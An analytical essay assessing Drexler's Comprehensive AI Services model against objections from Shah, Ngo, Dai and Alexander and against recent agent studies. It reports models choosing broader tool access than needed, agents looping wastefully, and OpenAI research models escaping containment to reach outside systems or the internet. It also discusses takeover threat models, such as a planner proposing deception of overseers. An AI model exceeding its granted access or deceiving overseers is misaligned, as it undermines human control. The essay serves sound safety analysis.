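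In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates when they tested ten models on email, online shopping and file management. In 600 requests, the model had to choose a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for a type of job. In another 1,543, it already had a skill and had to choose tools for it. On this second test, the models went beyond the smallest sufficient set of tools in 44% to 61% of cases. This measure is strict because it counts any tool outside that set as excess, even a fairly harmless one.

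Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose a broader tool than necessary in 56% of the tool choices in *FORTIS*, but in only a few percent of the tasks set by Yang and colleagues. Differences in study design probably explain much of the gap. Yang and colleagues removed tasks whose wording made the narrow tools look weak. In *FORTIS*, Li and colleagues deliberately made the broad tools easier to use, with fewer details to fill in, and did not tell the models to prefer narrow ones. They report a failure rate of 92% where a broad option looked faster or simpler.

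Convenience explains these results better than a desire for power does. The models chose broad access when it saved effort or when something narrower had just failed, and nothing in the instructions penalised that choice. The maximiser in the invented example behaves the same way when the price is close to zero. Yang and colleagues also tried the equivalent of raising the price by training models to prefer the narrow tool and move up only when necessary. Unnecessary use of broad tools fell substantially, and the models kept their general abilities. Instructions in the prompt helped less, especially after failures. Drexler's conditions therefore seem achievable, but ordinary safety training had not reliably met them.

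Agents also waste resources. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that users had described online. In 15.4% of the reports, an agent kept running without making real progress, and in 9.1% it used far more resources than the user expected. One agent repeatedly tried to stop itself but stayed stuck in a loop. In 4.5%, the agent stopped too early. These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often agents fail, but they suggest that developers have not yet eliminated the waste that Drexler expected optimisation to remove.

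The more serious cases come from OpenAI's own research. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and the company paused staff access after seeing kinds of failure its tests had missed. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that the model had also helped disprove a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Even when a task has a definite end, as a mathematical problem does, a system without a budget or a deadline has no reason to stop before reaching it.

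In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). As a second reason for caution, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework.

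OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another incident that followed within weeks, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Internet access alone is weak evidence that a model seeks resources without limit, because a model may look outside its environment for help with a finite task. The paperclip-maker would do the same if extra access had no drawback.

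OpenAI responded with limits outside the model. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Drexler recommends such restrictions alongside bounded tasks and expects them to work on systems at any level of intelligence. They can work whatever the model's goals are, but only if the model can't get past the barrier, and in both of these incidents a model did.

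## Can a collection of services replace a single general agent?

Limiting each task makes AI safer overall only if bounded services can together do everything people want from AI. If some valuable work needs a single general agent, someone will probably build one, even if the services themselves are safe.

### How services become general

Any fixed list of services leaves gaps. A translation system and a Go program can't together schedule a hospital's operations. Drexler fills the gaps with a service that builds other services. If the hospital wants scheduling software, the development service asks the staff what they need, suggests designs, builds and tests the software, and then monitors and upgrades it. Each step is a bounded task that other services perform, and so is improving the development service, a regress Drexler calls "loopy, not infinite".

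No system in the loop has to modify itself, because learning can be separated from doing the work. Drexler points out that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already being competent. In people, learning and competence usually go together, but a released AI system can stay fixed while a separate process learns from its use. His example is self-driving cars, where a manufacturer pools the experience of thousands of cars, trains better driving software and sends it to all of them.

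Developers can automate this work one task at a time. By 2017, researchers had used AI to find better network designs, training algorithms and settings, though people still had to define what each search could cover. Drexler expected such choices to depend on human insight "for some time to come", but he thought even partial automation could greatly speed up research. By Amdahl's law, if AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly, research goes ten times as fast, and any further gain has to come from the tenth that people still do.

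### What would an AGI agent add?

Drexler disagrees with people who expect AGI agents because they think self-improving AI will inevitably become an agent. He argues that a system would have to be good at AI development before it could make itself dangerous, and that its developers could use that skill in ordinary research, as they would already have done with weaker versions. He sees no compelling reason for them to "package and seal AI development processes in an opaque box".

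Others think AGI agents would be too useful to resist. Drexler answers that people want AI for particular jobs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no job needs every skill. CAIS also includes, by definition, services that coordinate the others and give users one seamless interface. He writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, so anyone who thinks an agent could do more either misunderstands the model or rejects it, perhaps as unfeasible.

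This makes his claim about abilities almost true by definition, but leaves open whether coordinated services can do the same work as well and as cheaply. Drexler thinks they can, because an AGI agent would need all the same abilities, and its builders would also have to fit them into one autonomous, self-modifying system. They would also lose some safety measures that services allow, such as testing each component separately and having competing systems criticise each other's proposals.

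### Does a system of services act as one agent?

Drexler also rejects the idea that a set of highly capable services would amount to a single agent. He starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under this theorem, an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A single service can easily meet this standard of consistency. Even a system that does nothing, or acts only once, meets it. But a group of agents that each meet the standard may not meet it collectively.

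A standard voting puzzle, which Drexler doesn't use, shows how this can happen. Suppose three services choose among plans A, B and C by majority vote.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A utility function u for the group would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible.

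A more fundamental difference, according to Drexler, is that a client can ask one service for a proposal and then ask a competing service to criticise it. Treating the services as one entity ignores this option.

These arguments show that services need not form a single agent, but they don't show that services won't act like one in practice. A company can pursue profit for decades even though its employees disagree about many things. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into an AGI agent, and says the accidental emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern".

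### Would one system work better?

In January 2019, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published a summary of Drexler's report with his own objections. He agreed that services would come first, because systems with separate parts tend to be available sooner and to need less computing. But he expected a unified agent to outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one. His evidence was the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system on a whole task without dividing the task into parts themselves. This approach had already overtaken systems built from separate parts in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be overtaking them in robotics.

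Two years later, Shah put the claim more carefully. For any task, he wrote, the unified system does better on the kinds of cases it trained on once it has enough data, computing and model capacity. Harder tasks need more of all three, so he expected systems with separate parts to handle the most complex tasks at any given time and unified systems to take them over later.

Drexler doubted that anyone could train a truly general system end to end, because it would serve many different purposes. He also thought that separately learned skills would transfer better. A system that learns only from roads, for example, may rarely see a child chase a ball, which is common in playgrounds. In emails that Shah later posted with permission, Drexler added that subjects such as celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links, so merging them would gain little. He argued that any method of integrating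 skills inside an agent, including joint training, should work equally well between services.

Shah granted that separate parts would handle unfamiliar cases better, but replied that the more tightly people integrate services, the harder it becomes to tell what information each one has. His reply is strong because joint training might make services competitive only by removing much of what made them safer.

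Ngo described a similar dilemma in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. For example, while writing his review, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay.

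Ngo accepted the use of modules but objected to requiring that people understand what each one does, which he thought would make a system very uncompetitive. Without that requirement, he noted, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the whole could still be dangerous. He also worried that the service coordinating the others might need broad knowledge and have to perform very long tasks to carry out complex plans. Shah answered that this coordinating service could itself consist of bounded services. Ngo had anticipated that answer and thought the real disagreement was over whether such a coordinating service could compete.

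Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) was more sympathetic. He compared services to machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while people built the car, the crane and the gun separately. But some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, offer few past examples to learn from and seem to need general common sense. Drexler agrees that a service for such a task might need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as it works, but denies that it has to be an agent. Alexander wasn't sure about that, and he also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. He expected that if agents were more effective, there would eventually be pressure to build them.

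### Joining a planner to an executor

Shah's other main objection was that Drexler had neglected agents that learn or plan while in use. Separating training from use offers less protection if the finished system has memory and can plan. Shah later explained that such a system could make a plan to take over the world, read textbooks on the subjects the plan required, and wait until it was confident of success, so it wouldn't have to learn by trial and error.

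In the comments on Shah's summary, the AI safety writer Wei Dai asked why nobody would assemble an AGI agent from the available services. Shah replied with an example of two bounded services. One thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and the other carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Shah said the combination would be generally intelligent but would not pursue subgoals such as self-preservation.

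Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. The planner might finish within the hour and still produce a plan that involved deceiving anyone who could interfere, or even human extinction. A person could review the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry might have removed that review and optimised the plans for machines to execute.

Shah conceded that he had "definitely said the wrong thing there". The dangerous subgoals had moved "one level up", from the service to the plan it produced. He still thought they would be easier to deal with there, because people can inspect a plan more easily than a system's internal workings. People could also ask the planner to interpret a request sensibly instead of maximising an outcome. But he admitted he couldn't fully explain his intuition.

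The concession weakens the argument that a system made of bounded services will itself be bounded. For example, a service that stops after an hour can write a plan that takes ten years to carry out. Shah pointed out that Drexler probably wouldn't call the combined system an AGI agent, since its aim changes with each request and people have a chance to examine the plan. That chance makes the system safer only if people use it.

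### Time to prepare

Drexler expects superintelligent services to arrive before AGI agents and hopes that people will use the interval to build defences. AI systems would search for possible attacks and design countermeasures, and security services would then watch for physical threats and have ample resources to stop them. He thinks this "unopposed preparation" could let people coexist with agents that don't share their values.

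Dai didn't see where the interval would come from. If advanced services make an AGI agent easy to build, the two should arrive at nearly the same time. Anyone who thought an agent could take over the world before the defences were ready would also have a strong motive to build one quickly. Dai guessed that Drexler expected AGI agents to require extra conceptual breakthroughs, but he found little argument for this in the report. Shah agreed that the point was crucial and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

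Drexler's own concessions make the interval look less secure. He writes that services would lower the barriers to building AGI, and that AGI seems likely to "be realized unless actively prevented". So he allows that people may build AGI agents, even though he claims these agents offer no compelling value.

Dai also worried that dangerous services could arrive before those that help people avoid serious mistakes. Many of the dangerous ones might need only narrow technical skill, while the protective ones might need broad judgement.

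### Drexler after large language models

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought the report's abstract model fitted reality "quite well", even though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". He had imagined specialised systems, but one general technology could now translate, summarise and write code. He argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to a role with further training or instructions. The roles can still be bounded, but the model in each role now has the knowledge to do many other things.

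He also conceded that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that AGI agents would be more complex than services. He thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and now considered their development likely. But he still knew of "no persuasive argument" that powerful unitary agents were more valuable.

Drexler predicted that the most versatile services would coordinate other models and work much like general agents that follow human intentions. Users might notice little difference between these services and the unified agent that Shah expected. The two would differ in how developers built them and how easily developers could inspect and change their parts.

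Drexler's more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps the main idea. He argues that AI will speed up its own development without a breakthrough in self-improvement, and asks "where is the self?" To control very capable AI, he recommends "agency architectures" modelled on how people already organise large projects.

In *Import AI 441*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with intuiting, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first appear as many interacting services rather than one independent agent. This is a fair description of the products, but a less accurate one of the models behind them.

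### Evidence from current systems

In his 2019 review, Alexander wrote that nobody would be able to ask a service that runs presidential campaigns to design a rocket. People now make both kinds of request to the same model. Shah and Ngo were right that one system could profitably combine many skills, and Drexler underestimated how much training one model on unrelated subjects would improve its performance in each.

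Developers can also run a general model as a team rather than as one continuous agent, and they already do this with copies that plan, write code or check each other's work. These teams divide labour as Drexler described, but their members aren't developed separately.

That matters for safety because copies may share the same weaknesses. Two checkers that each miss 10% of serious mistakes will together miss only 1% if they fail independently, but still 10% if they have identical blind spots. Drexler says that diversity among systems is essential to independent checks, and in 2023 he suggested creating it through different training and instructions. Anthropic's automated check on Claude Code's commands misses some dangerous ones, but it shows that a separate check can still be useful.

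Division of labour may also occur inside a single model. Bownds (2026) describes a paper arguing that strong reasoning often comes from a simulated debate within one model, called a "society of thought". The paper recommends building teams of agents with distinct roles and institutional checks, much as Drexler does. If it is right about the internal debate, that supports Drexler's view that dividing up work improves thinking. It also supports Ngo's point about the lobes of the brain, because developers can't easily separate the participants and test them.

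Drexler's account of AI research has held up better than his expectation of specialised systems. In his 2023 update, he pointed out that developers were already using language models to generate training data for language models. They were also using AI to supply the feedback in reinforcement learning, a job people had done before. Each use automates a step of AI development, as he had expected. But he acknowledged that fast research in which AI keeps improving AI had not yet occurred, so these examples don't show how far this automation can go.
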